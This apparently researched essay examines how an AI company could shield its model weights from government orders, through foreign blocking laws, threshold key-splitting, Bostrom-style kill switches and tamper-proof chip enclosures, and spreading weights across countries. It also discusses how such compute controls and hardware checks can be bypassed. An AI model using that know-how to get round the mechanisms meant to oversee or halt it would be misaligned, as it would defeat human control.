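Daily fines for refusing an order soon exceed most foreign penalties for obeying it. The maximum fine for a company under the French blocking statute is €90,000, which a fine of $50,000 a day would exceed by the third day. The maximum under China's Data Security Law is 5 million yuan, or about two weeks of fines at the same rate. But a company can't pay to keep an employee out of prison, so an employee who would have to retrieve the files in Paris may have a much stronger reason to refuse than the company does.

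### Blocking rules and how often governments enforce them

Governments have passed several kinds of law to stop companies from obeying foreign orders.

| Rule | What it restricts | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| French blocking statute (1968, extended in 1980) | Supplying business or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through treaties | Six months in prison; fines of up to €90,000 |
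| Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Treating a foreign order as sufficient grounds for disclosing personal data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU blocking regulation (1996) | Complying with certain listed American sanctions laws | Set by each EU country |
| Article 36 of China's Data Security Law (2021) | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval | Up to 5 million yuan and loss of the business licence |

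The French statute covers "economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical" information, according to the translation in *Aérospatiale*. Model weights would probably count as technical information. But the statute applies only when someone wants the information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, not submit it as evidence, so the statute might not have applied to its February demand even if Anthropic had kept every copy of the weights in Paris.

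France has seldom enforced the law. In the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, a lawyer received a €10,000 fine for seeking information to use in American litigation. Since 2022, companies that receive a foreign request have had to report it to SISSE, an office in the French economy ministry, which can give them a formal opinion within a month. A company can show that opinion to a foreign judge as evidence that France takes the matter seriously, though a recent prosecution would be stronger evidence.

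Article 48 of the GDPR says that EU countries may recognise or enforce a foreign order to transfer personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without one, a company may still be able to send the data under the regulation's other grounds for transfers abroad. It needs a lawful basis for disclosing the data and a separate one for transferring it. European regulators do impose large fines over transfers. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, for example, was for routinely sending Europeans' data to the United States, which is quite different from answering a single court order.

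Article 48 of the GDPR can protect model weights only if they contain personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each one separately. The EU's Data Act may help protect weights that contain no personal data. Since September 2025 it has required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. An AI company that rents storage in Frankfurt might benefit, but the duty falls on the cloud provider, so an American court could still order the AI company to retrieve its own files.

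The EU blocking regulation goes further than a ban on disclosure. It forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions laws it lists, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. But the listed laws concern countries such as Cuba and Iran, and don't include the Defense Production Act, American export controls or ordinary subpoenas.

Article 36 is the broadest of the disclosure rules, since it covers data of any kind stored in China. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar rule for personal data. China has also passed measures against foreign sanctions. A 2021 law forbids people and organisations to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and China added detailed regulations for applying it in March 2025. Few penalties under Article 36 have been published. American judges have often ordered parties to produce evidence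 despite Chinese law. In 2022 a judge in California ordered a Chinese company accused of using pirated chip-design software to send 24 computers to the United States for inspection. She rejected its argument that Chinese privacy law required its employees' consent.

Governments have an understandable reason not to enforce laws that forbid companies to obey foreign orders. A French prosecutor who charged a company for obeying an American court would be punishing a French employer for giving in to pressure that the statute was meant to protect it from. But each time France declines to prosecute, the next company has a harder time persuading an American judge that it risks prosecution in France. A host state that wants its law to protect model weights from foreign orders would have to be willing to punish a company it had invited in.

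### OVHcloud's choice between French and Canadian law

OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, is now testing this defence in Canada. On 19 April 2024 an Ontario court ordered it to produce customer records linked to four internet addresses. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police wanted subscriber information and metadata, but not the contents of any messages, for a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The order covered the French parent company and its Montreal subsidiary. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, court documents show that the subsidiary has no technical access to the data the parent stores in Europe.

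The French government supported OVHcloud throughout. SISSE warned in letters in May 2024 and January 2025 that giving the data directly to the Canadian police would be illegal. The French justice ministry promised to speed up a treaty request, and OVHcloud preserved the data so it would be ready. In September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey nevertheless upheld the order against both companies.

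The Canadian privacy lawyer David Fraser describes the judge's reasoning in *What digital sovereignty?* (2025). She found enough evidence that the subsidiary had "possession or control" of the data, partly because it had previously given police information about an address hosted in Germany. The parent had no office in Canada, but she held that its "virtual presence" gave the court jurisdiction. She accepted that the French statute applied but gave it little weight because France rarely enforced it and she saw no real risk of prosecution. She also held that the police did not have to use the treaty and that the national security interest outweighed comity.

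Fraser thinks the judge was wrong on nearly every point. The idea of a virtual presence came from a 2018 case about Craigslist, which had already told police that it would answer a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected the court's jurisdiction. He argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent, and that advertising a global network does not change that. He warns that if judges treat past cooperation as proof of control, subsidiaries will have reason to stop cooperating. He also argues that a law remains binding even if prosecutors rarely enforce it, and that Canadians would be outraged if a French court ordered a Toronto company to break Canadian law.

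His most persuasive objection is that the order was unnecessary. France had offered to provide the records through the treaty, so Canada could have obtained them without making anyone break the law. The judge's assessment of the French statute is easier to defend, since France's record gave her little reason to expect a prosecution. But two warning letters from the office that administers the law did not change the result, even though they were better evidence of France's resolve than most companies can offer.

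The judge set a deadline of 27 October 2025, and OVHcloud asked Ontario's Superior Court to review the ruling and suspend the order. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with obstruction of justice and failing to comply with the order. It said it would contest the charges and that French authorities could still process a treaty request within weeks. The maximum fine for failing to comply is C$250,000, but Canadian law sets no limit on the fine for a company convicted of obstruction on indictment.

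OVHcloud says it made each subsidiary legally independent so that customers' data would fall under the law of the country where it is stored. An AI company that put its weights in a separate subsidiary in each country would have roughly the same structure. The Canadian court disregarded the separation between OVHcloud's companies, and 27 months after the original order the French parent was facing criminal charges in a country where it says it does not operate.

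A political agreement may eventually do more for companies like OVHcloud than the blocking statute has. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) examines the EU's conditions for closer digital ties with Canada by imagining that the United States had demanded them. One condition would stop Canadian police and security agencies from using powers over cloud providers that conflict with EU rules on government access to data, which would give Canada a commercial reason to respect those rules. Meanwhile, Canada's Bill C-22 would let courts authorise police to request subscriber information and transmission data directly from foreign platforms. Geist expects this to weaken privacy safeguards.

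### The conflict procedure in the EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, includes a procedure for these conflicts. The regulation lets authorities in one EU country order a service provider's office or legal representative in another to produce a user's data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. It covers communications services and some services that store or process data for users. Providers based outside the EU that offer these services there must appoint someone in the EU to receive the orders. The regulation concerns users' data in criminal cases, so it would not give a prosecutor a general way to demand a company's model weights.

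A provider that believes an order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU has ten days to object. It must explain which foreign law applies and how obeying the order would break it. It can't object merely because it stores the data abroad or because the other country has no similar order. If the authority that issued the order still wants the data, it must ask a court in its own country to review the objection. The provider doesn't have to produce the data while the court decides.

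The court first decides whether the foreign law applies and forbids disclosure. If the law does not, the court upholds the order. If it does, the court weighs the interests the foreign law protects, the investigators' need for the evidence, how closely the case and the provider are connected to each country, and the penalties the provider might face abroad. The court may ask the foreign government for information before deciding.

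American providers will probably use this procedure often, because the Stored Communications Act limits how they can answer foreign governments directly. Unlike the CLOUD Act's motion to quash, the European procedure does not require an agreement between the two countries. It also suspends the order automatically, which would have helped OVHcloud in Canada. The European Commission's 2018 proposal would have required the court to cancel an order if the foreign government objected on certain grounds, such as protecting fundamental rights or national security. Legislators dropped that requirement, so a court in the country that wants the evidence makes the final decision, even if the foreign government objects. If the court upholds the order, a provider that still refuses risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

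### When a conflict delays, redirects or defeats an order

Delay is the most likely benefit. Interhandel kept its lawsuit alive for a decade, and OVHcloud had still not given Canada the records after more than two years. A company gains most from delay when the order will lose its value, for instance because a newer model will replace the one the government wants or an election may bring in a government that doesn't want it. It gains little if it must pay a growing fine, or if the government can apply other pressure in the meantime.

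A conflict of laws can redirect an order to the foreign state's government if that state offers the requesting government a workable alternative and has enough influence to make it accept. Switzerland did this with the UBS accounts. France promised Canada quick help with data that OVHcloud had already preserved, which was a better offer than China made in 2019, but Canada did not have to accept. For an AI company, redirection means that the host state, rather than the company's home state, decides whether to provide the weights.

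Outright defeats are rare, but they do happen. In 1983 the Seventh Circuit refused to enforce a tax summons for records at a Chicago bank's Athens branch, because employees who disclosed them could be imprisoned under Greek law. But it told the trial judge to consider making the bank seek permission from the Greek authorities. In 2021 the Second Circuit threw out a $147 million price-fixing judgment against Chinese vitamin C makers, concluding that Chinese law had required them to fix prices. China's commerce ministry had told the American court the same thing.

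Those companies had not arranged the conflict. The Greek branch kept ordinary records about customers in Greece, and the vitamin makers sold their products under Chinese rules that applied to the whole industry. The judges took the foreign penalty seriously, or the foreign government had openly required the conduct. An AI company that wanted similar treatment would need real business in the host country, a law there that clearly forbade the transfer, and a government willing to defend that law in an American court. Even this would help only if the company kept no copy of the weights at home and could not obtain them without the host state's permission.

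### Orders to stop a service

The defence is usually weaker against an order to stop a service, because few laws require a company to keep providing one. If an American judge orders a company to produce emails from Paris, it may have to break French law to obey. If the US government orders it to stop serving French customers, it can usually obey without committing a crime in France. Customers may sue for breach of contract, but the company can often argue that government action excuses the breach, and many contracts say so.

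The EU blocking regulation is the main exception, but it has worked poorly. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the list of laws that European companies must not obey. Large companies such as Total left Iran anyway, since they had more to lose in the United States. Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company whose parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States, cut off service to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. The bank sued, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German court could cancel the termination if the company had acted to comply with American sanctions. But the German court had to consider whether doing so would cost the company too much, including the losses it might suffer in the United States, which makes it easier to excuse companies from the European law when they are more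 exposed to American pressure.

A customer abroad can still get its service restored when the company has no firm legal duty to cut it off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. India had leverage over Microsoft because of the company's large business there, while the EU's sanctions did not clearly bind an American company serving an Indian customer.

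A foreign statute cannot replace the chips or payments that another government cuts off. A French judge could order an AI company's French subsidiary to keep serving its customers, but the subsidiary could obey only if it could already run the model without help from headquarters.

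## Dividing keys among people in several countries

OVHcloud's French parent could give Canada the records it wants, but argues that it should not have to. A company that divides a key among people in several countries tries to make itself unable to obey an order without help from people the government can't reach. If the company has encrypted its weights and no employee has the whole key, a judge could fine it every day without obtaining a readable file.

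The mathematics of dividing a key is simple and has held up since 1979, but the people who hold the keys and the computers that use them are much less dependable.

### Shamir's method

The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard threshold scheme. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *t* points determine a curve whose equation has *t* coefficients. The company picks a random curve of this kind that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each keyholder one point on it. Any *t* keyholders can work out the curve and find the secret. A group with one point fewer learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a curve of the same kind that passes through their points.

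Take five keyholders and a threshold of three, and suppose the key is the number 7. To keep the numbers small, everyone divides each result by 17 and keeps only the remainder. The company picks two more numbers at random, here 4 and 2, and forms the equation

f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x²

Keyholder 1 receives f(1), which is 13. Keyholder 2 receives 6, the remainder when f(2), which is 23, is divided by 17. The other three receive 3, 4 and 9. The company then destroys the equation and its own copy of the key.

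To recover the key, three keyholders have to find f(0). For keyholders 1, 2 and 3, the general formula for a curve through known points reduces to

key = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 39 − 18 + 3 = 24

and the remainder after dividing 24 by 17 is 7.

Suppose a government has captured only keyholders 1 and 2. It knows the key is the remainder when 21 plus the third person's share is divided by 17. But that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each would give a different key. The government knows no more about the key than it did before it captured anyone, and faster computers won't help. Real schemes replace 17 with a prime number of about 77 digits, because 17 keys are few enough for anyone to try them all.

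Each share is as long as the secret, so a company would normally encrypt its very large weight files with one short key and divide only the key.

The computer that creates the key holds all of it. The computer that later combines the shares does too, and could keep a copy. Cryptographers have partly solved both problems. Keyholders can generate a key jointly, so that no machine ever has all of it, and each can carry out part of a decryption without revealing a share. But a successful decryption still produces readable weights, and whoever has those no longer needs the key. The company also had readable weights when it trained the model, so the scheme protects them only if the company has deleted every other readable copy, which outsiders can't easily check.

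### The odds of coercion

Unlocking the weights takes *t* of the *n* keyholders and blocking access takes *n* − *t* + 1, but those counts don't show how likely a government is to succeed at either.

Suppose the home state asks *n* host governments to coerce the keyholders who live in their countries. Each host government does so with probability *p*, whatever the others decide. The chance that the home state gets at least *t* shares is

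P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from k = t to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* keyholders from *n*. With five countries, a probability of 0.2 and a threshold of three, the chance of exactly three shares is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.0512. Adding 0.0064 for four shares and 0.0003 for five gives 0.058.

| Threshold (of five) | Chance of forced access | Chance of forced blocking |
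|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.263 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.672 |

A company worried mainly about theft of its weights might choose a threshold of five, but it would then have a two-in-three chance of losing access to them.

In practice, blocking access is probably easier than the table suggests. Forcing access requires one party to collect the captured shares, whereas governments can block access without cooperating or even wanting the same thing. Keyholders also fall ill, lose their shares and change their minds. If each is unavailable for any reason with probability 0.3, a threshold of three locks the company out 16% of the time and a threshold of five 83% of the time.

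### When one state can reach several keyholders

The low figures for forced access depend on host governments deciding independently. Suppose three of the five belong to an alliance, and either all three coerce their keyholders, with probability 0.2, or none do. With a threshold of three, the chance of forced access rises from 0.058 to 0.2, because the alliance can coerce enough keyholders by itself. With a threshold of five, it rises from 0.0003 to 0.008. If all five governments act together, the chance is 0.2 at every threshold, the same as if one person held the whole key.

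The most obvious way for one government to compel all the keyholders is through a shared employer. If all five work for the company, its home state can order the company to collect their key shares, and a judge would probably find that the company controls what it can demand from its staff. American courts can also subpoena US citizens who live abroad, so an American in Zurich adds less protection than a Swiss citizen there would. A foreign keyholder, however, may need an American export licence.

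If the board can replace all five keyholders and issue new shares by itself, a government needs to compel only the board. Issuing new shares under Shamir's method requires *t* of the old ones, so a company whose board can do it alone must have kept the whole key somewhere.

A company that wanted real independence would choose keyholders who do not work for it, have different nationalities and live in countries that often disagree, but it would then have little control over them.

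### MacAskill's nine countries

MacAskill's proposal gives the shares to governments. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop the models.

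The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the nine founding countries. Two thirds of them, or six, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights, so any four could block decryption. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. MacAskill wants these measures mainly in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded.

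The United States would already have one share and need five of the other eight. If each of those governments gave in independently with probability 0.2, the chance of getting five would be about 1%. But Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. If those four always decided together, the United States would need them and any one of the remaining four countries, and its chance would be 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 12%. Even the remaining four are not very independent, since Germany, Japan and South Korea all host American troops. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets, which is also a reason to expect them to act together.

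The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could veto any major decision, such as deploying a model, because these would need two thirds of the votes as well as the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But each country's key would count equally, so six other founders could unlock the weights without American consent and run them in the half of the data centres outside the United States. An American president might find this arrangement hard to accept.

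MacAskill would divide the keys only if this is technically feasible. In a footnote to the version Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he grants that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. He also gives a milder alternative there, suggested by researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. Members could then withdraw their contribution, but they could not stop an American government that had seized the rest. MacAskill adds that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal.

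An AI company could copy the key arrangement without the rest of the project. Governments would be harder to coerce than individual keyholders, who can be arrested when they travel. But governments bargain with one another over trade and defence, and if a company gave key shares to nine of them, any four could keep its stored model locked for their own reasons.

### Bostrom's switch

Bostrom suggests a way for other countries to stop American data centres that are already running. Each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages at regular intervals. Only the key's owner can sign a message with it, but anyone can check the signature. The data centres would keep operating as long as they received at least *N* valid messages.

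In his example no single country can halt the data centres, but any two thirds of the countries can. With nine countries, any six must be able to halt them by staying silent. The data centres would then receive only three messages, so *N* has to be four. Each message would need a date, or a government could record old ones and replay them.

He also mentions a scheme in which enough countries together could send a command to disable the hardware. Requiring regular messages to keep the machines running is safer for the countries abroad, because a government that seized a data centre could cut its cables before a disabling command arrived. If the machines needed regular messages, cutting the cables would stop them. A long network failure would also stop them. A company could reduce that risk by making each message valid for longer, but if messages were valid for three months, a government that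 seized the data centre might be able to use it for three months.

MacAskill's keys control who can read the stored weights, but they give no further protection once six founders have released their keys. Bostrom's messages require continuing consent, but they don't keep the weights secret. If the weights are readable inside the data centre, agents who control the building could copy them and run them on other machines. Bostrom also suggests moving some data centres and weights abroad.

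### Whose hardware?

Each scheme needs equipment that keeps enforcing the rules after a government has seized the building. An engineer can delete the check on Bostrom's messages if it runs in ordinary software, or route around it if it runs on a separate box at the entrance to the network.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) present the most developed design for something sturdier in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in or out of the chip. The second processor could encrypt weights before they leave, so that only approved chips elsewhere could decrypt them. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would wipe its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A group of states could control the rules by requiring several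 of their signatures on any update. The chip could also be set to stop working unless it received a new update every three months or so, which comes close to Bostrom's switch.

Nobody has built this system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the work to take several years and early versions to be less secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) surveys related ideas, such as chips that stop working without a current licence, and counts hardware changes among the measures least ready for use.

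Chipmakers already sell a weaker form of protection called confidential computing, which encrypts data in a server's memory and lets the server prove what software it is running. It helps against a dishonest cloud employee, but a state with unlimited time in the building is a much stronger opponent. In October 2025 academic researchers showed they could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by connecting less than $1,000 of equipment to the memory.

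Even perfect enclosures would not hold a country to an agreement if it can make its own chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a country could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the second processor. The United States is the hardest country to constrain because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and the government could order them to supply replacements or sign altered software for existing ones.

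A government with a readable copy of the weights could get around Bostrom's switch by using replacement chips. This wouldn't work against MacAskill's scheme if the weights were still encrypted when the government arrived, because no chip could run the model without the decrypted weights. MacAskill's scheme therefore depends less on the hardware, at least until someone starts the model.

### The internet's root key

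A threshold scheme with keyholders from many countries has protected a central part of the internet since 2010. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged the address it receives, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates the system, manages that key.

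ICANN keeps copies of the key at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, drawn from the technical community around the world, and at least three must take part before staff can activate a module. Another seven volunteers hold parts of the key that protects the backups, and rebuilding from a backup takes five of them. About four times a year, officers and staff meet at one of the sites to sign the keys the system will use over the following months. ICANN broadcasts these ceremonies and publishes the records.

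The arrangement makes it hard for an employee to misuse the key in secret, which is its main purpose. It offers much less protection from the American government. The smart cards that activate the modules stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and the officers carry only the metal keys to the boxes. A search team with a warrant and a locksmith would find the modules and the cards in the same building, regardless of the officers' nationalities. ICANN needed a locksmith in February 2020, when a safe would not open and it had to postpone a ceremony.

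Two months later the pandemic kept most officers from travelling. Several sent their metal keys to ICANN staff, who held the ceremony in California while the officers watched online. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. This was a sensible response to an emergency, and the officers had agreed to it, but within a few weeks of disruption, keys held around the world had been handed to staff in one country. An AI company whose customers were waiting for a restart would feel at least as much pressure to gather its keys in one place.

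The root key is also easier to protect than weights because it can be replaced if stolen, while a company that loses its weights has no similar remedy. If the US government seized the key and signed false records, network operators could notice and configure their systems to trust a new one.

### Telegram's divided keys

Telegram, a messaging service launched in 2013, operates from Dubai and has more than a billion users. It has long presented divided keys as a defence against governments. According to its *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*, Telegram stores ordinary chats in data centres that belong to different legal entities in different jurisdictions. It says it splits the decryption keys into parts and never keeps them in the same place as the data, so a government would need court orders from several jurisdictions to obtain the chats. The company also says it has disclosed "0 bytes of user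 data" to third parties.

Outsiders can't confirm this, because Telegram does not publish its server software or explain who holds the parts. But splitting the keys offers limited protection, because the company's servers need them for any chat that isn't end-to-end encrypted, for example when someone opens old messages on a new phone. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices can read a message. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) that Telegram leaves this feature off by default and does not offer it for group chats. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, likewise concludes that Telegram can technically read chats without it.

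The split may therefore protect the data on disks that police take from one data centre. It would not stop the people who run Telegram from fetching a conversation through the working service, just as Microsoft's staff in the United States could fetch emails stored in Dublin.

Telegram's claim to have disclosed zero bytes of user data was already doubtful before France became involved. From 2018 its privacy policy allowed it to give the authorities a user's IP address and phone number if a court order confirmed that the user was a terrorism suspect. Durov said the company had not yet done so, according to RFE/RL's *Telegram CEO Defends New Privacy Policy, Says User Data Still Safe*. According to Android Police, Der Spiegel found four years later that Telegram had answered several requests from German federal police about terrorism and child abuse suspects, while its website still gave the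 figure as zero.

Russia was the first state to demand the keys themselves. Its security service, the FSB, asked for them in 2017, and CryptoSlate's *Russian Supreme Court Orders Telegram to Hand In Its Encryption Keys* reported the following year that Telegram had lost its appeal. Telegram still refused, and in April 2018 a Moscow court ordered internet providers to block the service. Durov had told his lawyers not to attend the hearing, according to Fortune (2018). Russia lifted the block in 2020 without having obtained the keys, as far as anyone knows. Telegram was protected mainly because its founder and engineers were out of Russia's reach, Durov having left the country in 2014.

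### Durov's arrest in France

France did not need the keys to act against Telegram's founders. In March 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the brothers Pavel and Nikolay Durov after Telegram failed to answer a judicial request to identify a user in a child abuse investigation, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *French authorities issue arrest warrant for Telegram co-founder Nikolay Durov* (2024). Police arrested Pavel at Le Bourget airport outside Paris on 24 August.

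Durov spent four days in custody before magistrates charged him, set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving the country, as AFP's *French prosecutors charge Telegram founder Pavel Durov with ‘complicity’ in illegal acts* (2024) reported. The investigation covered the sale of drugs and child abuse material on Telegram and, according to Fortune (2024), a refusal to help the authorities carry out lawful wiretaps. Some charges concerned supplying encryption tools without the declaration that French law requires. The most serious charge relied on a January 2023 law that makes the operators of online platforms criminally liable for certain illegal transactions, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Reuters' *France uses tough, untested cybercrime law to target Telegram's Durov* (2024) found no equivalent in other countries, and no prosecutor had yet won a conviction under the French law.

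On 23 September 2024, a month after his arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would give authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of people who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Telegram's policy had previously limited such disclosure to terrorism suspects.

| Period in 2024 | French requests fulfilled | American requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4 | 14 over the first nine months |
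| April to June | 6 | |
| July to September | 210 | |
| October to December | 673 | 886 |

Over the whole year, the disclosures concerned 2,072 users in France and 2,253 in the United States.

Durov maintained that little had changed. He wrote in October 2024 that Telegram had been disclosing criminals' IP addresses and phone numbers in most countries since 2018, and had answered more than 2,000 requests from India in each completed quarter of 2024. He attributed the European increase to officials starting to send requests through the correct channel. That may explain part of the French rise, but not the jump in the United States, where the European channel does not apply. The Indian figures are also hard to reconcile with either the old policy or the claim of zero bytes disclosed. The arrest is the most likely reason for most of the change. In December 2024 Durov told the magistrates that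 he had "realised the seriousness of all the allegations", according to AFP's *Telegram boss faces French magistrates over app’s role in organised crime*.

France let Durov travel to Dubai in March 2025 and lifted its remaining travel restrictions that November, but the case continued. Magistrates questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026), which cited Le Figaro. On 31 July his lawyer told RIA Novosti that he had nothing to say about the continuing investigation (*Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции*, 2026). On 29 July Russia had charged Durov with aiding terrorism and issued an international warrant for him. The FSB accused Telegram of failing to remove channels that Ukrainian intelligence had used to organise attacks, according to Connor's *Russia charges Telegram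 founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (2026).

No public evidence shows that any government has obtained the contents of ordinary chats from Telegram. *Not a single byte* (www1.ru, 2025) reported that Durov repeated in April 2025 that the company had never disclosed a byte of private messages and would leave a market rather than weaken its encryption. Dividing the keys may have helped, but there is no sign that France ever tested the arrangement by trying to collect the parts. Telegram's refusal to fetch messages would have had the same result without divided keys.

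The keys did not protect IP addresses and phone numbers, which Telegram could hand over in response to a single court order. They also did not protect Durov from arrest or prevent him from changing the company's policy by himself. The new policy applied far beyond France, so American police benefited from an arrest that French magistrates had ordered.

A government that wanted an AI company to change its conduct could do the same. Even if the weights stayed locked, the chief executive could still loosen the rules on military use, release customers' records or withdraw a model, and any of these might be what the government wanted in the first place.

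### Running the model means unlocking it

An AI company has to decrypt its weights to run them, just as Telegram has to decrypt chats to display them. Once the keyholders have released the key to a server, they can't take it back, and the decrypted weights stay in its chips' memory while the model runs. Police in the server's country can enter the building, keep the power on and make the staff copy the weights.

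This problem is worse for a busy service, because its machines often fail and restart. If a company runs a model on 10,000 servers and each one restarts once a year, about 27 restart every day. No company could wait for three people in different time zones to approve each restart, so it would keep a working key in the data centre for an automatic system to use. Anyone who controlled that system could unlock the weights without consulting the keyholders.

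Cryptographers have found ways to run a model without unlocking its weights. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, but it takes so much extra computation that it is impractical for a large model. Another method splits the weights into random-looking pieces and gives them to several servers, which calculate the answer together without any one of them having the complete weights. In 2023 a research system called PUMA ran a model with seven billion parameters this way and took about five minutes to produce each token, or fragment of a word.

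Putting the servers in different countries would slow the joint method further. Suppose a model has 100 layers and the servers must exchange messages ten times for each layer. At 0.08 seconds for a round trip across the Atlantic, the messages alone would take 80 seconds per token. Better methods would need fewer exchanges, but a government could still stop the model by switching off a server the calculation needed.

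The company may also want the local government's help to protect its weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that keeping weights from determined foreign states may be impossible without government assistance. A company that accepts this help lets officials learn how it protects its servers, and perhaps lets them into the building.

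Divided keys are therefore most useful for weights that nobody is running, such as a retired model, a backup or a new model that the company has decided not to release. Keyholders would need to act only a few times a year, as ICANN's do, and the company could set a high threshold because a delay of a few days would do little harm. For a model in daily use, the country where the chips are matters most.

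## Keeping model weights and data centres in several countries

A company that wants its model to keep running if one country's government turns hostile needs chips and weights in another country. It can keep a full copy of the weights in each country, with local staff who can run the model without help. It can put different layers of one model in different countries, so every answer has to pass through all of them. Or it can run the model in many countries from headquarters, which keeps the master copy, loads the weights onto each site's machines, and controls the keys and updates.

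Large AI services already work much like the centrally run version. Since September 2025, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has been able to send requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to data centres around the world, according to an Amazon notice cited in *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026). A machine abroad needs readable weights while it answers a request.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can stop it | What one seizure yields |
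|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy in each country | The staff at any one site | Nobody, unless every host state acts | The whole model |
| Different layers in each country | All the sites together | Any one host state | A fragment that can't answer anything |
| Many sites run from headquarters | Headquarters | The home state everywhere; a host state at its own site | The whole model, if agents can read the memory of running machines |

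Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. A company should therefore probably assume that a determined host state could extract the weights from any site that runs the whole model.

### Dividing the layers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token passes through every layer in order. If the layers are in different countries, intermediate results have to cross a border for every token, whereas in a centrally run service only the question and the answer cross the border.

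Cunningham (2026) measured the delay from splitting a model between two machines in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. He kept the first two and last two layers of a seven-billion-parameter model on a local machine and put the other 28 on a rented one, with a round trip of about 0.08 seconds between them. At one token per round trip, the network alone limits such a system to 12.5 tokens per second, and it managed about 8 to 11. Guessing several tokens at once helped only a little, because on average the system kept only 1.2 or 1.3 tokens per trip.

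Dividing the model among more countries would make it slower. With four countries and 0.06 seconds for each hop between them, each token takes at least 0.24 seconds, so an AI agent that writes 100,000 tokens needs nearly seven hours even if the computing takes no time. Commercial chat services usually produce tokens milliseconds apart, according to *WANSpec* (2026). Total output need not fall as far, because each site can work on other users' requests while it waits. A divided model would therefore suit bulk work, such as summarising a large archive overnight, better than conversation.

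Splitting the model across countries would also make it fragile. Suppose four countries each hold one part, and each site has a one-in-ten chance of being out of service. The model needs all four parts, so the chance that it works is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Keeping each part in two countries raises that to 96%, but it also gives a hostile government two places to get each part. If that government has a one-in-ten chance of getting into any one site, its chance of collecting all four parts rises from 0.0001 to 0.0013. That is still small, so duplicating the parts looks worthwhile if the company can find eight suitable countries and tolerate the delay.

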